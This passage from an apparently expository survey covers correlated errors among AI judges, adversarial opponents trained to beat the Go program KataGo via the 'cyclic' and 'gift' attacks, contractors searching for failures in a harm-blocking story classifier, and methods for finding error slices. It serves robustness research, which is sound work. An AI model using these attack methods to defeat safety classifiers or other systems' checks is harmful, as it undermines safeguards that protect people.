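where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives about 2.2 votes. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

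All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' answers to those 51 may be defensible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

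Human errors can also be correlated, but probably less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Neither a vote among these models nor a program that picks the best model for each problem could get those 17 right. The answer keys for a few of them may be wrong.

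The format of a test can hide such failures. Chen compared 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong. With so many models, at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong.

Choosing a checker from a different model family may help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

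shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 15% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same 6.8%. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this overlap to 5.6%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 10% of false claims, the overlap is 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two average correlations in this example, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, with one method of reading judgments from models' internal activity. With this method, pairs from different families shared errors on 8.9% of false claims, slightly less than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors, 8.9% against 8.4%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than whether they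 came from the same family.

Contradictions expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both have made an error. In the models' text answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the test. It cannot catch an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

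### What larger models and better data remove

Larger models and better data remove many known errors. On *Humanity's First Exam*, newer models are much more consistent on easy questions than models from a few months earlier. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models came back into agreement faster late in training, while smaller ones never fully did. In the experiment with sentence patterns, the largest model scored 84% on paraphrases within a subject area, compared with 53% for the smallest, but it was no better than the smallest at handling a pattern from another area.

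Training a model against some shortcuts can also help with others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 image-reading models on 124 misleading patterns. Further training on artificial examples of some patterns improved results on other patterns but lowered overall performance.

The benefit of more data depends on the cause of the blind spot. Ten times as much data from the same source contains about ten times as many old cars, so a failure caused only by their rarity may well disappear. But a shortcut that works throughout the source will still work in the larger dataset, so training won't penalize the model for using it until someone adds examples that contradict it.

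The evidence of progress also comes mainly from failures that people already know how to test for, so it does not show how many unknown failures remain. Even a known failure can be hard to remove, as unsuccessful attempts to repair Go-playing systems have shown.

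## Does training on the failures found remove a blind spot?

When someone finds an input on which a model fails, the developer can add it to the training data with the right answer. This usually corrects that failure, but it may not correct related ones that nobody has found yet. The most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go. Developers repaired programs that play at or above the level of the best humans, and researchers then trained new opponents against the repaired versions. The repairs stopped nearly all the known attacks, but the new opponents found others, most of them variations on the same idea.

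### Searching, repairing and searching again

Adversarial search is a deliberate search for inputs on which a model fails, and adversarial training is further training on the inputs that such a search has found. Developers can combine them in a loop:

1. Freeze the current model so that it stops changing.
2. Search for inputs on which it fails.
3. Train the model further on those inputs, mixed with ordinary data to preserve its other abilities.
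4. Freeze the repaired model and search again.

Without step 4, the developer knows only how the repaired model performs against a fixed attack, one developed against the old model. An adaptive attacker starts a new search against the repaired model. A model can withstand every known fixed attack and still have a worst-case error of 1.

Suppose a model for the earlier task of comparing two numbers is wrong on every tie, and a search finds that it gets 5 and 5 wrong. Further training on that failure may teach the model to handle all ties or only this one, and it will pass a second test on 5 and 5 either way. We can find out which happened only by testing other ties, and there are about 4.3 billion of them with 32-bit numbers.

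A new search that finds nothing is not proof either, because a different method or more computing power might have succeeded. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a program's robustness partly by the computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it. Each successful attack puts an upper limit on that amount. Experiments cannot establish a lower limit, because nobody can try every possible way of training an opponent.

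### Capturing a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

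A cyclic group is a closed ring of stones. In the cyclic attack, the program under attack has a ring that encloses some of the attacker's stones, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. The program could easily save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which have few liberties and no way to escape. But it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures the ring, which is large enough to decide the game.

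### An opponent trained against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered this attack by training an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

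The attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained attacker would lose almost every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker version. Each time the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

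The first attacker found a different weakness. When KataGo played without search, the attacker tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The fault was easy to describe, so a conventional rule could fix it completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program, which found the cyclic attack.

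The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the patch, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 41 of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 36 of 50 when it used ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

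The attacker is not a strong Go player, and amateurs beat it. In a typical game that the attacker won, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its estimate therefore gave no useful warning.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, each a day of computing on one V100, an older Nvidia processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the weakness before this targeted search found it.

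### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was predicting KataGo's replies, not its opponent's, and it plays too poorly to beat either program through ordinary play.

People adapted the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the game records. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore did not depend on one exact sequence of moves or on one program's weights.

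### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a new type of network. For each, they trained new attackers against the finished program. The table gives the main results against cyclic attacks. The last column shows the compute used to train the new attacker, including the older attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

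| Defended program | Its training cost, GPU-days | Win rate of earlier attackers | Win rate of a new attacker | New attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | 0% for the original attacker | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3% at 4,096 visits for the December attacker | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
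| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 28,296 | A few per cent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Transformer network | 563 | 2.5% at 512 visits for the original attacker | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

**Hand-made positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's practice games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The other games were ordinary, so the repair accounts for only a small part of the training listed in the table.

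By May 2023, the network had been repaired enough to win all 50 games against the original attacker with just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with the December 2023 network and got the 65% win rate in the table.

They also trained an attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find a different attack. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones. KataGo seems to play as if it could capture one stone back, but that move would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker then revives a group that had looked lost. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, although it worked much less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo's network receives an input that marks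 forbidden moves, so the error did not come from missing information.

Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But another attacker, after only 293 GPU-days of further training, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits by inducing a larger, more elongated ring. Pelrine copied this version of the attack by hand and beat the December network with it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

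Tseng and colleagues next automated the loop of attack and repair and ran it for nine rounds, starting with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the repaired defender. Over the nine rounds, repairing the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as many.

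At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and it could also beat the earlier attackers. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers played badly by normal standards. The defenders also lost a little general strength. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender.

The attacker trained against that final defender won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Since it had developed alongside the defenders, the researchers also trained two new attackers against the final defender alone. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the repairs had made strong attacks harder to find from scratch. All of these attackers still used rings, though the shapes and the stones inside differed, and a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend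 against all of them.

The experiment also shows that a failed search for attacks doesn't prove a defender is robust. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own defenders, but the final attacker later beat every one of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had kept refining a mediocre strategy instead of finding a better one.

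KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which could fail on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

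The transformer's single loss came from a different weakness. Its opponent played a notoriously difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo had also handled badly. KataGo's developers had fixed this by training it on positions from that sequence, but the transformer's training did not include them.

The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, and Pelrine could also beat the transformer by hand. The attacker's total training compute, including the original attack on KataGo, was more than four times the transformer's, so the result does not show that an attacker trained from scratch with little compute would succeed.

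### What goes wrong inside the networks

The error can depend on a single stone. Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position that contained a ring and that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer's estimate for the original position was also correct, at 6.5% for White.

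Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison inside KataGo, using two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The network's internal activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Adversarial training changed the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This links those channels to the error, but it does not explain what the network calculates there or why the training fails on other rings.

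A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks may recognise rings better than a purely convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks. They took 24 published games in which a ring was already on the board, and each network played on from every position 30 times against the original cyclic attacker. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed network.

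This is a large improvement, but only against a fixed attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original attacker but lost most games to a retrained one. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker, so the mixed network could have a similar weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may cause the blind spot, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. But Ju and colleagues trained both Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of the ring positions. So self-play is probably not the whole explanation, although these networks were much smaller than KataGo's best.

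KataGo has changed considerably since the attacks. Its training site announced a larger type of network in May 2024 and another "very strong large model" in April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks and that they misread complicated fights less often. The Go experiments described here did not test these networks, so the published win rates may not apply to them. KataGo's strength ratings can't show whether the newer networks are still vulnerable, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and if both players misjudge rings, neither has a reason to build one.

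### A repair outside games

An older experiment with language models had a similar result. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. On ordinary text, the classifier had already reduced the share of harmful continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Contractors then looked for harmful continuations that it missed, and the researchers trained it on those.

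After this training, the contractors took about twice as long to find a failure. The average time rose from 20 to 44 minutes for contractors working alone and from 13 to 26 minutes for those using a software tool. The classifier's performance on ordinary text did not drop. The contractors were adaptive attackers, meaning they could adjust to the repaired classifier, and they still found a failure in less than an hour on average.

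Training on known failures can also reduce failures outside the training examples, as it did for the image-reading models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. Over the first four rounds, the Go defenders also became steadily better against a cyclic attacker that none of them had trained against, but later rounds brought no further improvement.

### A structural limit or too little training?

The Go results could mean that current networks and training methods cannot reliably learn some simple concepts. Amateurs learn to defend against cyclic attacks after a short explanation. The repaired programs had trained on many examples of rings but still lost to new ones, and changing the network did not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues propose that a robust program should at least avoid blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid. None of their programs met this standard, because an amateur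 who took over at the critical moment could almost always stop the attacks.

The other possibility is that the programs needed more varied examples. Tseng and colleagues observe that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing power than finding it, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. Nine rounds may have been too few. Nearly all the computing power went into finding attacks, so a faster search would allow many more rounds. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make new attacks take too much computing power to find.

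No new attack on KataGo took more additional training than the one before, though each should have if the repairs were closing off the available attacks. It took 1,155 GPU-days of additional training to reach a 47% win rate against the May 2023 network, 1,098 to reach 65% against the December network, and 293 to reach 75% against the May 2024 network, all at 4,096 visits. But the later attackers started from one that had already been improved, and the training methods differed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker took so long partly because it happened to settle on a narrow form of attack that was hard to improve.

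These figures are evidence that a modest number of extra examples will not be enough, but they do not establish a permanent limit. All the full-strength programs in these experiments learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying to train programs against a varied population of opponents, or to keep updating them while people are attacking them. Better generalisation would also help, since a program that learned the general rule for rings would not need an example of every shape.

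Results on different board sizes hint at how much coverage might be enough. Tseng and colleagues' attackers won with cyclic or gift attacks only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger. KataGo's developer considers the 8-by-8 game tentatively solved, because the program can work out most of the best opening lines. Smaller boards have far fewer possible games, so training and search can cover much more of what an attacker might try. Tseng and colleagues chose not to study the smallest boards because they do not expect AI systems to come that close to perfect performance on complex real-world tasks.

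## How are blind spots found in data already collected?

Adversarial training can begin only after someone has found a failure. Many developers have only a trained model, some labelled examples and a list of the ones the model got wrong. Most of these errors may be isolated, but some may share a property that nobody recorded, such as the age of the car in a photograph. Slice discovery searches for groups of errors that share such a property. The groups it finds are possible blind spots, which the developer still has to test on other data.

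The examples should be held out from training because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out.

### From a list of errors to a slice

When the data do not already label the groups, most methods take three steps:

1. A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs end up close together.
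2. An algorithm looks for regions with many errors.
3. A person or another model describes what the inputs in a region have in common.

Suppose that each vector has just two numbers, so that eight photographs of cars become points on a map:

| Photograph | Position | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | right |
| B | (1, 2) | right |
| C | (2, 1) | right |
| D | (2, 2) | wrong |
| E | (6, 5) | wrong |
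| F | (6, 6) | wrong |
| G | (7, 5) | wrong |
| H | (7, 6) | right |

Photograph D lies among photographs that the model gets right, so it may be an isolated mistake. E, F, G and H lie close together, and the model gets three of the four wrong. If all four show old cars, "old cars" is a plausible description of the slice. But if all four cars are also red, the colour may be causing the mistakes, and eight photographs are too few to tell whether the cause is age or colour.

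### Three ways to find a region

The Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes its vectors from the last hidden layer of the model under test. It moves a weighted region around the map. Each example gets the weight

k = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

where the distance is measured from the region's centre, and a larger τ makes the region narrower. The method looks for the centre and the τ that give the highest weighted average loss, on condition that the weights add up to at least a minimum S.

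Without this minimum, the region could shrink onto photograph D alone and show an error rate of 100%. With S = 3, the best choice in the example centres the region on E with τ = 0.25. The weights are 1 for E, 0.75 for F and G, and 0.5 for H, so the weighted error is 2.5/3, or 83%. The group's actual error rate is 75%. The weighted figure is higher because the search moved the region's centre away from H, the only one the model got right. Any method that looks for high error is liable to exaggerate it in the same way.

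d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. They tried the method on a model that judges whether product reviews are positive or negative. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently rated as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were much less informative, because almost all of them had star ratings that contradicted the text.

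Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use vectors from models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions to give a picture and a matching phrase similar vectors. Domino assumes that each example comes from one of several slices, and that each slice has its own typical vectors, labels and predictions. How well an example fits slice j depends on the product

P(slice j) × P(vector | slice j) × P(label | slice j)^γ × P(prediction | slice j)^γ

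A larger γ favours slices whose members share the same kind of mistake over slices whose members look alike. To describe a slice, Domino averages its vectors, subtracts the average for the most common class and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder. For a slice of old cars, the subtraction would remove most of what the vectors share with cars in general.

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues proposed, compresses the tested model's vectors to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third coordinate and sorts the points into clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. If it split the eight photographs into A to D and E to H, the first cluster would score 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the second would score 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.

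All three methods depend on vectors that place the members of a slice close together. If the network that produces the vectors ignores a car's age, old cars will be scattered among new ones and no region will stand out. When Eyuboglu and colleagues searched for slices in natural images, their precision was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the tested model's own vectors than with CLIP's. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a shortcut, probably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent that cue.

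### Tests on planted blind spots

To measure how often such methods succeed, researchers need models whose blind spots they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the known slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure.

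A model trained on real data may also have blind spots that nobody planted. If a method reports one of those, the test counts the discovery as a mistake. Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck to avoid this problem. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes, and the model predicts whether each picture contains a square. To plant a blind spot, the researchers mislabelled every training picture that contained a chosen combination of features, such as a square together with a striped circle. They trained 100 models with one to three blind spots each. The models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, which makes further blind spots unlikely.

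A proposed slice belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures come from there. A method has found a blind spot if the slices belonging to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures. Then:

discovery rate = blind spots found / all blind spots

false-discovery rate = proposed slices that belong to no blind spot / all proposed slices

The researchers repeated the experiment with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, planting blind spots such as "elephants with people". The table also includes Barlow, an older method based on decision trees.

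| Method | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False-discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All the methods did worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds for them from 80% to 50%. The false-discovery rates leave out models for which a method found no blind spot, so they make the methods look somewhat better than they are. No such rate is available for photographs, because nobody knows all the blind spots of the models used there.

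As the number of blind spots in a model rose from one to three, every method found a smaller share of them and made more false discoveries. The methods often merged several blind spots into one slice. More specific blind spots, which require more features to occur together, were also harder to find. The Spotlight was an exception on drawn shapes but not on photographs. This is a serious weakness because these blind spots are rare, so an ordinary test is likely to miss them too.

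The comparison may favour PlaneSpot, whose inventors also designed the test. They tuned every method on 20 extra models with known blind spots, which a developer with a real model would not have. It is also unclear whether failures caused by wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally.

### Starting from a list of properties

More recent methods often name the properties first and then look for errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with properties that safety experts consider relevant, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour. CLIP labels each image for each property, and a search program called SliceLine ranks groups of images that share one or two of these properties, using each group's error rate and size.

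The weak point is that CLIP makes mistakes. Suppose a model fails on 60% of people with hats and 5% of people without, but only half of the images that CLIP labels "hat" show one. The error rate in the labelled group is then 32.5%, which makes the problem look about half as bad as it is. The researchers correct for this with the formula

true error = (a × p₀ − b × (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

Here a is the error rate among images labelled "hat", b is the error rate among the others, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of labels in each group that are correct. With a = 32.5%, b = 5%, p₁ = 0.5 and p₀ = 1, the formula gives 60%. People checked 60 images per property to estimate the labels' reliability. The formula assumes that the model fails equally often whether or not CLIP has labelled an image correctly, which was not always true in the experiments.

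In one test, a classifier recognised a person in 94.4% of about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The seven worst slices all involved hats, probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object. For women with hats, the estimated error rate was 38% using CLIP's labels and 61% after correction, compared with 69% using the dataset's own labels. The corrected estimate can also be too high. For people with hats and no beard, it was 69% when the true figure was 51%.

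Domino's top slice contained 64% of the same classifier's errors, so it was too broad to suggest a remedy. However, Gannamaneni and colleagues' method can find only weaknesses that involve a property on the list, whereas the older methods can find weaknesses nobody expected.

*GH-ESD* (2025) looks for slices of individual objects within a picture and tests each proposed pattern statistically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first predict named concepts and then derive an answer from them. It can tell whether a slice fails because the model gets a concept wrong or because the model derives the wrong answer from a rare combination of correctly predicted concepts, but it needs complete and accurate concept labels. For systems built on language models, *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to choose which tests to run first after a change. *HiBug2* (2025), which also labels properties first, notes that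 the field has no standard evaluation, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

### Confident errors on a labelling budget

Slice discovery requires labelled data, but a developer often has millions of unlabelled inputs and can label only a few. A common strategy is to label the inputs the model is least certain about. This finds many errors but misses those the model makes with high confidence.

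Random sampling is an inefficient way to find blind spots when the important cases are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a filter for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If the filter is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, people would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged.

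Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find web pages that the filter would get wrong. The reward rose with the filter's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. In an early version, participants mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then made finding missed hate speech a separate task.

In the final version, the filter misclassified 27% of the pages that participants submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For a second filter, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors participants found were pages the model had called harmless with 100% confidence. Because people chose the pages for their difficulty, these percentages measure how efficient the search was, not how often the filters fail in use.

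Later projects gave the searchers more guidance or a fixed collection to search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) derives simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions and challenges crowd workers with them. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest to find misclassified pictures in the public Open Images collection.

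Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, let an algorithm choose what to label. The method takes all inputs that a model has assigned to one class with enough confidence and sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts. After labelling one input from each group, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest score and labels a random input from it. Leaving aside labelling costs and an adjustment for inputs already used, the score is

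share of errors so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of labels from this group and N the number from all groups. The second term favours groups that the method has hardly explored. Suppose there are two groups, one with four errors in ten labels and the other with none in two. Their scores are 1.10 and 1.58, so the method tries the second group again. It returns to the first only after three more labels from the second have revealed no error.

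In a test on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the method searched mostly among groups of white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and rarely among white cats, which were included. It did better than choosing inputs at random or labelling the least certain ones first. But the test counted predictions as confident from 65% upwards, so it is weak evidence about errors made at 99% confidence. The method also requires errors to cluster and the available features to distinguish the clusters. If errors were spread evenly over the groups, it would do no better than random choice.

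### Failure reports from users

People who use a model may notice failures that its developers never thought of. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to explain in a sentence why a model had failed on a picture. They collected 163 reports on a model that detects eyeglasses with over 99% accuracy. Their program, Deblinder, extracts the main terms from the reports and places related ones, such as "frames" and "rims", close together on a map. Ten AI practitioners used the map to form hypotheses about the model's failures, and further training on pictures from the groups they identified improved the model.

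Here the workers saw only pictures that the researchers already knew the model had got wrong. Users of a deployed model could also report cases missing from the test data, as long as they can recognise a wrong answer.

Even many similar reports do not prove that a blind spot exists. If 20 people mention transparent frames, the model may still handle most transparent frames correctly, because people only report failures. The frames also may not be the cause of the errors. Perhaps the people in those pictures all wore their glasses low on the nose.

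### Convincing descriptions that are wrong

The same problem affects slices that an algorithm has found. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of 20 photographs and describe where an object-recognition model was failing. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the model's errors. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

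| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. How well a description fitted the group barely predicted whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions for those two methods. Three students who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

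Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms contribute to this. Because the algorithms select for high error, they may return only the failures from a group that the model mostly handles well, as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

A search through many slices will also find some that look bad by chance. Nine yes-or-no properties produce 18 single-property slices and 144 slices that combine two properties. Suppose a model has no blind spot and a 10% chance of getting each image wrong, and each combined slice contains 20 images. Each combined slice then has about a 4% chance of containing five or more errors, so on average about six of the 144 would show an error rate of at least 25%. A developer who looked only at the worst slices would see only these chance results.

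Acting on a wrong description wastes effort and can do harm. *HiBug2* reports that training a model further on 20 images from one slice significantly improved its accuracy on that slice but slightly reduced its accuracy on unrelated data. That reduction may be acceptable, but only if the blind spot being repaired is real.

### Testing a proposed slice on fresh data

A developer can guard against both chance findings and wrong descriptions by testing the description on data that played no part in the search:

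1. Write down the description, and decide how large a difference in error rate would matter.
2. Collect new inputs that fit the description, without looking at the model's answers.
3. Label them and compare the model's error rate with its rate on similar inputs that do not fit.

Suppose the developer collects 100 new images for each of the six suspicious slices and accepts a slice as a blind spot only if the model gets at least 20 of them wrong. A slice with the ordinary error rate of 10% has about a 0.2% chance of being accepted, so if all six have that rate, probably none will be. A slice with a true error rate of 25% would be accepted about 90% of the time. The test is this reliable because the developer chose the slices before seeing the new images. Picking the worst of many slices in the new data would again favor slices that look bad by chance.

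Comparisons can also help a developer tell whether the model fails on old red cars because of their age or their colour. The developer would need old cars in other colours and new red cars. If the model fails on the old cars but not on the new red ones, age is the more likely cause. Deblinder offers a related check. A developer edits a picture, for example by darkening a pair of transparent frames, and sees whether the model's answer changes.

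Finding enough new examples is often the hardest part, especially for a rare slice. Johnson and colleagues found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 of their 180 descriptions, so they left those descriptions untested.

These algorithms have no errors to group when a slice is missing from the data. If a dataset contains no old cars, they cannot discover that the model fails on old cars, and a result that shows no failures may be misleading. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on slices that the tool does not recover. Someone has to find or create new inputs to discover failures outside the collected data.

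## How are new inputs found on which a model fails?

Most searches for such inputs repeat four steps:

1. Propose an input.
2. Run the model on it.
3. Judge whether the output is wrong.
4. Use the result to choose the next input.

The training of opponents against KataGo followed this loop. The rules of Go determine who has won a game, so every failure the opponents found was real. Most tasks have no such definitive test for failure, and a poor test can make the results of a good search useless.

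Suppose a model gets 1% of the proposed questions wrong, and the judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 questions, the judge reports 100 real failures and 495 false ones, so only 17% of the reported failures are real. A search that found questions the model gets wrong 20 times as often would raise that share to 83%. Keeping the original questions but using a judge that rejects only 0.1% of right answers would instead raise it to 91%.

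Step 4 can make a judge's mistakes worse. If the judge wrongly rejects all answers on some topic, the topic appears to produce many failures, and the search keeps returning to it.

### Tests that need no known answer

A tester who doesn't know the right answer to a question may still know how the answers to two related questions should compare. Metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists in Hong Kong proposed in 1998, uses such relations as the judge. If f(x) is the model's output for the input x, a metamorphic relation has the form

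if x₁ and x₂ are related in a stated way, then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related in a stated way

In the earlier task, the model must answer 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one. For any two numbers, it must therefore answer 1 in at least one of the two possible orders. A tester can check this relation without working out the right answer. A model that has learned "greater than" instead breaks the relation when both numbers are 5, because it answers 0 in either order. But the tester needs another way to find ties, since random pairs of 32-bit numbers almost never tie. A model that always answered 1 would also pass every test.

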